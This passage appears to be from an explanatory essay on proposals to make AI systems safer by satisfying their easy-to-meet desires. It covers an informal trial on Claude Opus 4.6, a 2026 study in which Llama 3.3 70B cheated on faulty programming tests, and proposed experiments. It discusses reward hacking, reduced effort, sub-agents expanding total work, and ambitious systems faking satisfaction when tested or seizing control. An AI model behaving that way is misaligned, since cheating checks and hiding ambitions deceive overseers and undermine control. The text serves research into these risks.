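Mallen tried the procedure informally on Claude Opus 4.6, after showing it a draft of the proposal. In one of two attempts, the model reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with another $5 for doing the task well. In the other, it rejected both options and denied having hidden preferences that would be cheap to satisfy. Two conversations cannot establish what the model prefers, and a model trained to deny unwanted motives might give the same answers whether or not it had any. Mallen thinks the main obstacle is finding out what a system wants.

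Mallen also worries that a satiated system might try less hard. For instance, it might give up on a program after several failed tests if a desire for reward had kept it going. Further training might restore its effort, but might also make it harder to satisfy. He considers hidden ambitions a greater danger. If a system's motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious, satisfying the easy ones could leave the ambitious ones to drive its behavior. He also doesn't expect the method to work on systems vastly more powerful than humanity, which could be confident of taking control.

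*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (2026) tested part of this idea. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents about a fictional AI system that wanted a score of 1 on each task and nothing higher. They then showed it 200 examples in which it had not received its score and cheated on programming tests. Finally, they trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating. When they told the trained model that its score would be 1 whatever it did, it cheated about 10% of the time. When trained without the 200 examples, it cheated about 100% of the time.

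This could be satiation, but the model may only have learned to cheat when its instructions described it as unsatiated. When they did, it cheated even on simple problems with correct tests, where a model that wanted only the score would have had no need to cheat because an honest answer would have earned the same score. Promising the model a score of 0.5 or 0.9 would be a better test, since a real desire for a score of 1 should weaken gradually as the promised score approaches 1.

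### What evidence could settle

By definition, the example's agent wants only certainty, so it always has reason to make more effort when effort carries no penalty. Experiments can't test that, but they can show whether trained systems resemble this agent. Researchers could give an agent a finite task, penalize each extra check and vary the size of the penalty. An agent that weighs doubt against the penalty would check more as the penalty shrank, while one that had simply learned when to stop would do about the same number of checks whatever the penalty.

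The argument about the servant can also be tested. Developers could train a model to limit its own work, then let it launch other agents without penalty and measure the total work they all do. If the total grew with capability across successive models, this would support the prediction that the limit is a surface patch. For risk aversion, Thornley and MacAskill suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000.

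Hidden ambitions are harder to test for, because an ambitious system that expects a test may behave like a satisfied one, and nobody can safely test a system by giving it a real chance to take over the world. If each generation of models showed more restraint than the last, that would be evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction. But their prediction is about superintelligence, so they could reasonably reply that the decisive case had not yet occurred.
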